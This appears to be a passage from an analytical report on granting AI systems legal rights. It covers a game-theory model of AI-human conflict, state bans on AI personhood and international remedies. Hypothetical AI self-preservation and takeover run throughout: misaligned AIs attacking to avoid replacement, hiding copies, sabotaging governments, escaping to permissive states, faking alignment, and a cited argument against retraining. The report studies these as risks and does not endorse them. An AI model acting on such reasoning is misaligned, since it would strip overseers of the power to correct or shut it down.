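An American suspension order would normally reach only the copies of an AI in the United States, whether or not the AI was a legal person. If all the copies were one person, deleting the American ones might not end that person's existence, because copies abroad would survive. The right to continuity would then protect the American copies less. If each copy was a separate person, every deletion could violate that copy's right to continuity.

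Alexander and Simon focus on American law and leave AI citizenship aside. They expect many of their points to apply elsewhere because rules on fair procedure are similar around the world. Rules on when a state may detain someone differ more. The European Convention on Human Rights lists all permitted grounds for detention, including a criminal conviction, an infectious disease and "unsound mind". If an AI system had the same right to liberty as a human, a European government would have to justify a long preventive suspension on one of the listed grounds or change the law.

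Suppose a foreign state made an AI system a citizen and the United States wanted to shut it down. American courts would decide for themselves whether the system was a "person" under the US Constitution, regardless of its status abroad. A foreign company that owned the system would have a better claim, since the Constitution protects foreign companies' property in the United States. But in 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution. Foreign citizenship might therefore lead to a hearing about servers in Virginia, but it would give the system no constitutional defence for servers in the foreign state.

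The host state's law would determine whether it was lawful to switch off an AI on those servers. Its courts might balance the AI's rights against human safety, as Alexander and Simon recommend, but they might give less weight to the safety of people in other countries. The host state could also create a legal right to continued operation, without the exceptions that human rights normally have, and cite it when refusing to cooperate. Rights may be compatible with an off-switch, but that compatibility would not oblige a host state to keep one.

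Alexander and Simon mention in a footnote that governments might deport AI systems that are not citizens instead of detaining them. Deporting an AI system would presumably mean sending its weights to the host state and deleting the local copy. The system would lose nothing it needed, and the state that deported it could no longer reach it.

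## Would legal rights make conflict between AI systems and governments less likely?

Rights could make it harder for a government to switch off a dangerous AI, but they might also give the AI less reason to fight the government. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that rights could reduce conflict, using a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They would give capable AI systems some of the economic rights that companies have. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre think such rights would make humans lose control over AI.

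### Why each side would attack first

The model concerns *misaligned* AI systems, meaning ones whose goals differ at least partly from what humans want. These systems are about as capable as people and might defeat humans in a conflict, but they cannot be sure of it.

Under current law, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner of a misaligned AI has good reason to replace it. Salib and Goldstein point out that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than one with an 80% overlap. An AI that foresees its replacement has a reason to resist. Governments would back the owner, so the AI has a reason to disable them too.

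"Attack" in the model covers any human attempt to shut down, retrain or totally control the AI, and any attempt by the AI to stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Both sides attack with full force, because a half-measure would invite a counterattack. The payoffs are illustrative:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
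| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after two suspects who each do better by informing on the other but would both be better off if neither did.

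The result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were only 2,500, neither side would want to attack an opponent it trusted. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and say they chose the hardest one to solve.

Laws against harming humans would not deter an AI that already expects to be shut down, because it would have nothing more to lose by breaking them.

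### Why a right to exist would not be enough

Salib and Goldstein also test a right not to be needlessly shut down, deleted or reprogrammed. Under this right, the owner could still make the AI work constantly for human goals. In their first version, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

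This peace is fragile. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, so humans and an obedient AI have only 3,999 to share. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so no division can satisfy both.

The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because its owner loses something with every improvement in how the AI is treated. If AI systems were growing stronger each year, humans would be tempted to attack while they still had the advantage. So the right that most worries Bengio might do little to prevent conflict.

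### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs such as the deliberate destruction of property. An AI could then offer to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which it could use for its own goals.

Without courts, this exchange would be another prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein assume that an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side and no exchange is worth 1. A cheat who takes the vaccine without paying gets 5, and the victim gets 0. If the victim can sue, damages and legal costs leave each side with 2, so the cheat ends up with less than an honest exchange would have given.

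A contract never to attack each other would be worthless, because nobody could enforce it after a successful attack. Small contracts are enforceable, and the parties can keep making them. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack. If trade continues beyond that point, the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
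| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI trades** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

With rights, an AI does best by trading if it expects humans to keep trading. If it expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of 0. In this model, rights therefore make peace a stable outcome, but not the only one.

Peace also requires both sides to expect trade to last. Suppose there is a 1% chance after each exchange that trade ends for good, perhaps because a better model takes the AI's customers. The AI can then expect an average of 100 exchanges, worth 300 in total, which is far less than the 5,000 it would gain from a surprise attack. Trade is worth more only if the chance is below 0.06%. Salib and Goldstein leave out such discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges, but that is true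 only if the discount is very small.

The payoffs are invented, so the 0.06% is not evidence about real AI systems. But it shows how much the argument depends on the AI having a secure future, which may be hard to offer when developers replace their leading systems so often. The model also keeps the prize for attacking at 5,000, even though trade would create more wealth for an attacker to seize.

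Salib and Goldstein also cite empirical evidence that trade reduces violence between humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of countries also link trade to less conflict, but Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to AI.

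### The rights they would withhold

Salib and Goldstein think three other rights would make humans less safe:

- **Self-improvement.** An AI that suddenly became much stronger might no longer need peace, and humans who expected this would have a reason to attack first.
- **Reproduction.** An AI can copy itself almost instantly, so AI systems could soon outnumber humans and coordinate against them.
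- **Privacy.** An AI could develop dangerous abilities in secret, and each side would find it harder to judge the other's strength.

The proposal to reduce conflict by giving AI systems legal rights takes no firm position on political rights. Foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants can enforce contracts in American courts without being able to vote in federal elections, so an AI wouldn't need citizenship for the proposal to work.

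Limits on an AI's right to copy or improve itself would be hard to enforce. An AI that can rent computers can run copies of itself on them unless somebody checks. Denying an AI the right to improve itself also would not stop its developer from building a stronger one.

Other supporters of rights would go further. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, with the long-term aim of granting them many of the rights of adult humans. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that coerced AI systems will pretend to be aligned while plotting a takeover. It therefore proposes protecting them from any interference they haven't consented to, which would presumably rule out retraining. This looks less safe than Salib and Goldstein's plan, because it would also protect a system that was only pretending to be aligned.

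### What if the AI no longer needs humans?

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls giving rights to a system far more intelligent than humans "a recipe for disaster" in an opinion article, Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He expects such a system to compete with humans for computing power.

Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal is for less powerful systems, although they think humans could remain useful even to AI systems that are better at every task.

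They explain this with a lawyer, Alice, who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in legal fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. An AI might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers because it has more valuable uses for its own computing power.

Legal rights would discourage conflict through trade only if humans don't use up what the AI is short of. People can live without AI chips, so an AI short of chips could gain by employing people. But people need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI limited by energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

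Chips need electricity to run, and factories need it to make more of them, so an AI that was short of chips might want the energy as well. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee humans a living wage, and a stronger AI might prefer to take what it needs without paying.

A related objection is that law restrains only those who are weaker than the state. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the realist school in international relations, which holds that states obey international law only when they want to. They reply that law would still matter as a *Schelling point*, an option that people settle on because they expect others to choose it too. For example, two friends who lose each other at a station might both go to the main entrance. Their reply is a good answer when each side would keep the peace if it trusted the other, but it doesn't help against an AI that expects to win easily.

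### Would humans keep their promises?

If AI systems became rich, a government might be tempted to confiscate their property. Salib and Goldstein answer that by doing so, humans would lose the future gains from trade. They note that few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that the companies' property rights become worthless.

Salib and Goldstein's model treats "humans" as a single player, but in reality many people and institutions make the decisions. A history they quote in a footnote gives an example. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. This damaged the country's trade, but the king and nobility could do little to stop it, because the Inquisition was largely independent and used the money to find more victims. A government facing an election might also care more about this year's revenue than about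 decades of trade with AI.

An AI's promises raise the same doubt. An AI that was growing stronger could trade peacefully until it no longer needed to, so its record of honest dealing would be little evidence of what it would do next.

If the promises held, rights would also make legal penalties more effective. An AI with property has something to lose, so a fine could deter it. Salib and Goldstein therefore regard economic rights as a precondition for imposing legal duties on AI systems.

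### *The Rights Monster*

Hoel and Aguirre think granting personhood to today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They argue that human-like rights require consciousness, which current neural networks probably lack because of how they are built. They add that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, especially as they come to work more like swarms.

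That argument doesn't affect Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which depends only on how an AI behaves. Hoel and Aguirre's warning about company-like status does affect it. An interview with Aguirre, Future of Life Institute's *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*, gives their conclusion in its title. The following four steps are a reconstruction of how a company registration could lead to that result:

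1. An AI gains control of a company and its legal rights.
2. The company grows rich, and people come to depend on it.
3. The AI uses the money to obtain further rights or weaker rules.
4. Humans can no longer afford to take the rights away.

An AI can probably already run a company through a nominee director, and Delaware's draft would allow this openly. Whether the AI itself grows rich depends on who owns the company. Delaware's draft would give the profits to the owner, while Salib and Goldstein would let the AI keep its earnings. Human ownership limits the AI less if the owner doesn't understand the business and approves whatever the AI suggests.

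American history offers some support for the third step. Courts gave companies constitutional protection for their property in the 1880s, and ruled in 1978 and 2010 that companies could spend money on political campaigns. But the humans who ran those companies wanted the rights for their own purposes, whereas an AI might not want more rights, though Hoel expects some AIs to campaign for them. One right also doesn't automatically lead to the next. Companies still can't vote, and Utah and Idaho have already legislated against AI personhood.

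The last step is legally weak because, as Alexander and Simon point out, a state can dissolve the companies it creates. But it is much stronger economically. In 2008, the US government rescued several large banks because it feared that their collapse would wreck the economy. If AI-run companies handled a country's payments, electricity and food deliveries, its government might be unable to close them all, even if the law allowed it to.

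Salib and Goldstein rely on the same dependence to prevent conflict. In their model, humans don't attack the AI because they would lose too much trade. Mutual dependence gives both sides a reason not to attack, but if humans need the AI and it doesn't need them, only the humans have that reason, and Hoel and Aguirre's fear is justified.

Rights held by each AI system rather than by a company could shift power faster. Suleyman quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who expects that a few years after the first AI systems whose welfare matters morally appear, "their collective interests would outweigh those of all humans on Earth combined".

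Besides building AI that isn't conscious, Hoel and Aguirre recommend control by natural persons, registration, and decisions that humans can read. Human control could stop an AI from taking over a company or using its money to obtain further rights, but only if the human can read and understand the decisions and can refuse them. A nominee director who signs whatever arrives by email would not provide that control. Salib and Goldstein could accept registration and readable decisions, since they also oppose privacy rights for AI. The main disagreement is over whether an AI should ever own property and make contracts for its own ends.

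### If one state grants rights and another refuses

Salib and Goldstein's model does not include separate governments. This section infers how the model would apply if a host state granted an AI economic rights and an objecting state refused to, and the conclusions that follow are also inferences.

The AI would have a good reason to cooperate with the host, because it could earn money and go to court there. Its position towards the objecting state would still resemble the one in the first table, because that state would treat it as property or as a threat. The host can't reassure the AI about what the objecting state will do.

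Rights in the host state could even make that conflict worse. Suppose the AI earns 3 from each exchange in the host state, and the objecting state has a 1% chance after each exchange of shutting it down permanently. As before, the AI can expect to earn only 300 in total. It would gain a lot by reducing the chance of a shutdown, for example by lobbying the host for protection, hiding copies of itself or sabotaging the objecting state's computers.

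The objecting state could give the AI a reason not to attack without making it a legal person. If the state let the AI's company sell to local customers, the AI would lose that income by attacking. The host state could also fine the AI or confiscate its property if it harmed other countries. A host that depended on trade with the objecting state would have good reason to impose these penalties, while a hostile one might encourage an attack.

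Granting rights in one state could also make AI systems in other states, including copies inside the objecting state, more likely to try to escape. Salib and Goldstein mention that an AI without rights might try to escape to its owner's competitor in exchange for resources or a little freedom. A country that offered it property rights and access to courts would be a more attractive destination.

Hoel and Aguirre's steps could begin in a single permissive state. An AI could earn money there and spend it on companies and political campaigns in other countries whose laws allowed it. If the host government came to depend on the AI too heavily to confiscate its property or withdraw its rights, other states could no longer count on that government to restrain it.

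## Can governments prevent it if one country says yes?

A government can refuse to grant AI systems legal personhood itself. Four American states have passed laws against it, and they would have to repeal those laws to become host states. But the laws do little about an AI system that gets its status elsewhere, and other governments may see a business opportunity in granting it.

### Four state laws

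Idaho passed the first of these laws before ChatGPT existed, and AI was not its main target. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a Wake Forest Law Review article, Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The governor signed House Bill 720 on 31 March 2022, and it took effect that July (LegiScan, *ID H0720*, 2022). Under the statute, AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" (Justia, *Personhood Status*, 2023).

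The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* changed the definition of "person" in state law so that it "does not include" AI, animals, inanimate objects or environmental elements. The governor signed the bill on 11 April 2023, according to Plural's *HB 1361* (2023).

Utah's law has the broadest wording. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) provides that a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI and ten other categories, including plants, weather and astronomical objects. Governmental entities include courts, the legislature, local councils and any agency that makes rules or decides cases. The governor signed the law on 21 March 2024, and it took effect on 1 May. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged it as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief*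 (2025), and the case was still pending in June 2026.

Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of a person, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports the sponsors' complaints that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives and that chatbots had appeared on election ballots. The law doesn't seem to forbid either practice directly, but any Tennessee statute that requires an officer or candidate to be a "person" would now exclude an AI.

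### The bills that stalled

Legislators in eight more states have considered similar bills, according to *Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 report by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* is their summary of the findings. They found that many of the bills share nearly identical text. The sponsors' motives included religious belief, child safety, opposition to legal rights for rivers, and fear that companies would blame their software for accidents.

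Oklahoma's House approved HB 3546, a bill to prohibit AI personhood, by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), but the bill stalled in the Senate. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, told High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026) that he hoped to bring back some of his ideas. He had argued in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

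Wisconsin's AB 959 had a public hearing on 4 February 2026, but the Wisconsin Legislature's *Assembly Bill 959* (2026) shows no vote, and PRIA's *WI SB932* lists the Senate version as failed. Ohio's HB 469 was still in committee in November 2026. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said then that none of the committee's eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*. HB 469 lapses at the end of the year, when the legislature's two-year term ends.

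### What the laws do to an AI from elsewhere

None of the four laws expressly mentions legal status granted by another country. Utah's comes closest, because it forbids officials from recognising AI personhood as well as granting it.

Suppose Argentina went beyond its current bill and made AI agents legal persons, and one of them sued a customer in Utah over an unpaid invoice. The customer would argue that a Utah court could not hear the claim without recognising the agent as a person. The agent's lawyer could answer that Utah law defines legal personhood as rights and obligations "under the laws of this state" (Utah Legislature, 2024), while the agent's rights come from Argentine law. The customer would probably win, because letting the agent sue would give it a right in Utah.

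The agent would have a stronger argument under Idaho's wording, because a judge could reason that a court isn't granting anything when it recognizes a status Argentina has already granted. North Dakota and Tennessee only redefine "person" in their own statutes, so the agent would lose any rights those statutes give to a "person", but the effect beyond them is unclear.

The laws would hardly matter if a foreign company sent the bill instead, and they probably wouldn't keep out a Delaware company with an AI manager either. *Other general definitions*, a section of North Dakota's legal code, includes foreign companies among the organisations that qualify as persons. Idaho's law preserves the status of companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, so an opponent could argue that it doesn't protect a newer type, such as Delaware's proposed AIC. The opponent would still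 have to persuade a court that the company is itself "artificial intelligence".

The sponsors of the Idaho and Utah laws seem not to have had this case in mind. Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, found that they treated being genetically human as the test of personhood, yet both states made sure that companies remained legal persons.

Ohio's bill *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company. That would stop an Ohio company from openly putting an AI in charge, but applying the ban to a Delaware company doing business in Ohio would conflict with the rule that Delaware law decides who may manage that company. Under the bill, Ohio would also not recognise an AI as anyone's spouse, presumably even if the wedding took place abroad.

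State laws don't bind the federal government either. Congress could give AI systems some legal status itself, and federal law overrides conflicting state law.

### Are the bans premature?

Alexander and Caviola (2026) agree that today's language models probably shouldn't be legal persons, but they object to ruling it out in advance for every later system. If penalties could deter advanced agents, as Arbel and colleagues expect, a broad ban would remove that option before anyone had tested it. They would rather have researchers try limited kinds of legal status on a small scale, and they point out that an AI-run company could soon provide evidence, because the state laws don't address such companies.

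They also concede that AI systems could use legal rights to gain wealth or political power at everyone else's expense. To prevent this, they would consider banning AI systems from voting, or from using bank accounts or the stock market. They suggest a marriage law that also refuses to recognise AI marriages performed abroad, so they have given some thought to legal status granted by other countries.

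Banning AI systems from holding bank accounts could limit their leverage more than banning their recognition as legal persons, but the ban would also have to cover company accounts that an AI operates, because the AI could use those instead.

Brakel argues for bans on legal personhood for AI. Current law treats AI systems as tools and holds the companies that make them responsible, and he wants to keep it that way while developers move faster than governments can regulate. He points out that it took centuries to refine and constrain the legal personhood of companies, and he opposes repeating that process with systems that can copy themselves overnight. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles that the Future of Life Institute supports, also rejects legal personhood for AI.

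Another reason to legislate early is that a judge could take the first step towards AI personhood without any legislature choosing it. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects existing legal trends to lead towards some form of AI personhood, because courts reason by analogy and have already given rights to companies. Alexander and Caviola agree that the main effect of the state laws is to prevent judges from doing so.

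Most American voters seem to agree with Brakel. He cites the June 2026 Voters' Voice Poll, which the news site Center Square runs with the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights. In that poll, 77% favored treating AI as a tool and 11% favored eventual rights for it. Neither position describes a company that an AI manages and a human owns, so the poll is a poor guide to what voters would think of Delaware's plan.

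Both sides worry about mistakes that are hard to undo. On that ground, a ban on AI personhood is the safer mistake, because a legislature can repeal it with an ordinary vote and nobody would lose any rights. Taking personhood away from AI systems would be harder. Alexander and Caviola have a stronger case against bills like Ohio's that declare AI systems incapable of consciousness, because legislators can't settle a scientific question by voting.

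The Regulatory Review suggests a compromise in which a ban would either expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or be reviewed if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. None of the state laws or pending bills it examined contains either provision.

Legislators who mainly want to stop companies from blaming their software can do so more directly by banning that defense. Kalantry, who opposes AI personhood, notes that California now prohibits defendants in civil cases from arguing that their AI acted autonomously.

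### Why a country might say yes: ships and tax

A host state would collect the fees for registering AI systems, while much of the harm could fall on people in other countries. Shipping has had a similar problem for a century.

The law of the state that registers a merchant ship governs the ship's safety, crew and much of its taxation. In 1922, two American liners switched to Panama's flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 with help from Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, and had the world's largest merchant fleet by the late 1960s. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries.

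Governments first tried to solve this by tightening the rules on ships' nationality. A 1958 treaty required a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but didn't define one. A 1986 United Nations convention would have set out what the link required, but too few countries joined for it to take effect.

Port inspections worked better. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in 1978, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports against common standards. They detain unsafe ships, ban those they detain repeatedly and publish a ranking of flags. They tend to inspect ships with badly ranked flags more often, which gives registries that want customers a reason to raise their standards. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now rank among the better flags. The inspectors never had to dispute a ship's nationality or get Liberia's permission.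 They have less influence over ships that avoid their ports, and many tankers carrying sanctioned Russian oil have moved to small registries such as Gabon's.

Tax havens have a similar incentive. The British Virgin Islands has several times as many registered companies as inhabitants, and financial services bring in more than half of its government's revenue. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for the largest multinational companies. If a haven taxes a company's profits at 5%, another country where the group operates can collect the other 10%, so the company saves nothing by using the haven.

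Only a large holdout can do much damage to the global minimum tax deal. The Trump administration rejected the deal in January 2025, and a year later the participating countries agreed to exempt American-owned groups from its main top-up taxes.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects governments to face a similar choice over AI in general, between tolerating companies that shop around for the most convenient rules and splitting the market with incompatible rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, but Lancieri thinks differences between countries will make wider agreement difficult.

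### What one holdout could undo

*Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, Future of Citizenship's response to Harari's Davos talk, points out that global bans are hard to achieve and raises the question of alternatives. There are several, and they depend on other countries to very different degrees. The comparison below is inferred from how similar measures have worked in other fields.

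| Remedy | Who must agree | What one holdout could undo |
|---|---|---|
| International ban on AI personhood | Every state that might become a host | Nearly everything, because it could grant the status itself |
| Agreed refusal to recognise the status | The states where the AI wants to act | Little in those states, unless the AI works through an ordinary company |
| A required human controller | Each state, for companies it registers or admits | It could register companies without one and let them trade abroad |
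| Registration of AI-run companies | The states that keep the registers, and the banks and cloud providers that check them | It could keep a register that asks no questions |
| Conditions on market access | Only the state that sets them | Little in that market, but it could shelter an AI that doesn't need the market |

A treaty binds only the countries that join it, and one on AI legal status would be hard to draft. In 2005, after negotiators had failed to agree on a treaty against human cloning, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Almost every government opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about cloning embryos for research. Governments might likewise agree to reject AI citizens but disagree about AI-run companies, which Milei's government wants to attract. A breach would be easy to spot if a country openly passed a law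 making AI systems legal persons. A company whose nominee director takes orders from software would be much harder to detect, and a ban on AI personhood wouldn't cover it.

Governments can refuse to recognise an AI's citizenship without the consent of the country that granted it. When South Africa declared the black "homeland" of Transkei independent in 1976, the rest of the world refused to recognise it, and its passports were nearly useless abroad. An AI's certificate of citizenship could be nearly useless abroad for the same reason.

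Governments would find it harder to keep refusing to recognise companies, because businesses want contracts they can enforce. In 1991 Britain passed a law that lets its courts accept companies from territories it doesn't recognise as states. An AI person could own an ordinary company in its host state, so countries that refused to recognise the AI would have to check who owned every company from there. Their own citizens also couldn't sue the AI, because their courts would treat it as a thing, though they could still sue its developer.

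Governments could use the rules against money laundering to spread a requirement that companies have a human controller, without needing a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body with about forty members, sets standards that some 200 countries and territories have promised to follow. It expects banks everywhere to make identity checks much like those in the United States, and a company with no humans would fail them.

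The Financial Action Task Force puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them. Panama and the Cayman Islands improved their controls and came off the list in 2023. If the task force treated companies without a human controller as a weakness, small states would come under pressure even if they had signed no agreement. But its members decide by consensus, so one large member that wanted AI-run companies could block the change.

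If a rule required only a controller's name, companies would hire nominee directors to get around it. The shutdown oath in Delaware's draft is a better model, although officials would need to test whether the sworn statement was true.

Voluntary registration would not be enough, as Arbel and colleagues accept for their A-corps. If the main cloud providers and banks served only AI agents listed in an approved register, being listed in a lax register elsewhere would be of very little use.

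Conditions on market access are the nearest equivalent of port inspections. The EU already requires most foreign developers of general-purpose AI models to appoint a representative in the Union before putting a model on the market there. A government could also require insurance, a human who can suspend the system and a promise to obey shutdown orders. These conditions would apply whether the host state regarded the AI as a citizen, a company or property.

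This remedy works best for countries with large markets. If a small country demanded more than its customers were worth to an AI company, the company could leave, and the country would face the choice Harari described at Davos. Small countries could reduce this problem by agreeing to set the same conditions, as the European ports did.

But a cargo ship eventually has to enter a port, whereas an AI that earns its money in the host state may never need a foreign customer. Apart from the host government, the companies that supply its chips and cloud services would then have the most influence over it. The governments that regulate those companies are few enough to negotiate with one another.
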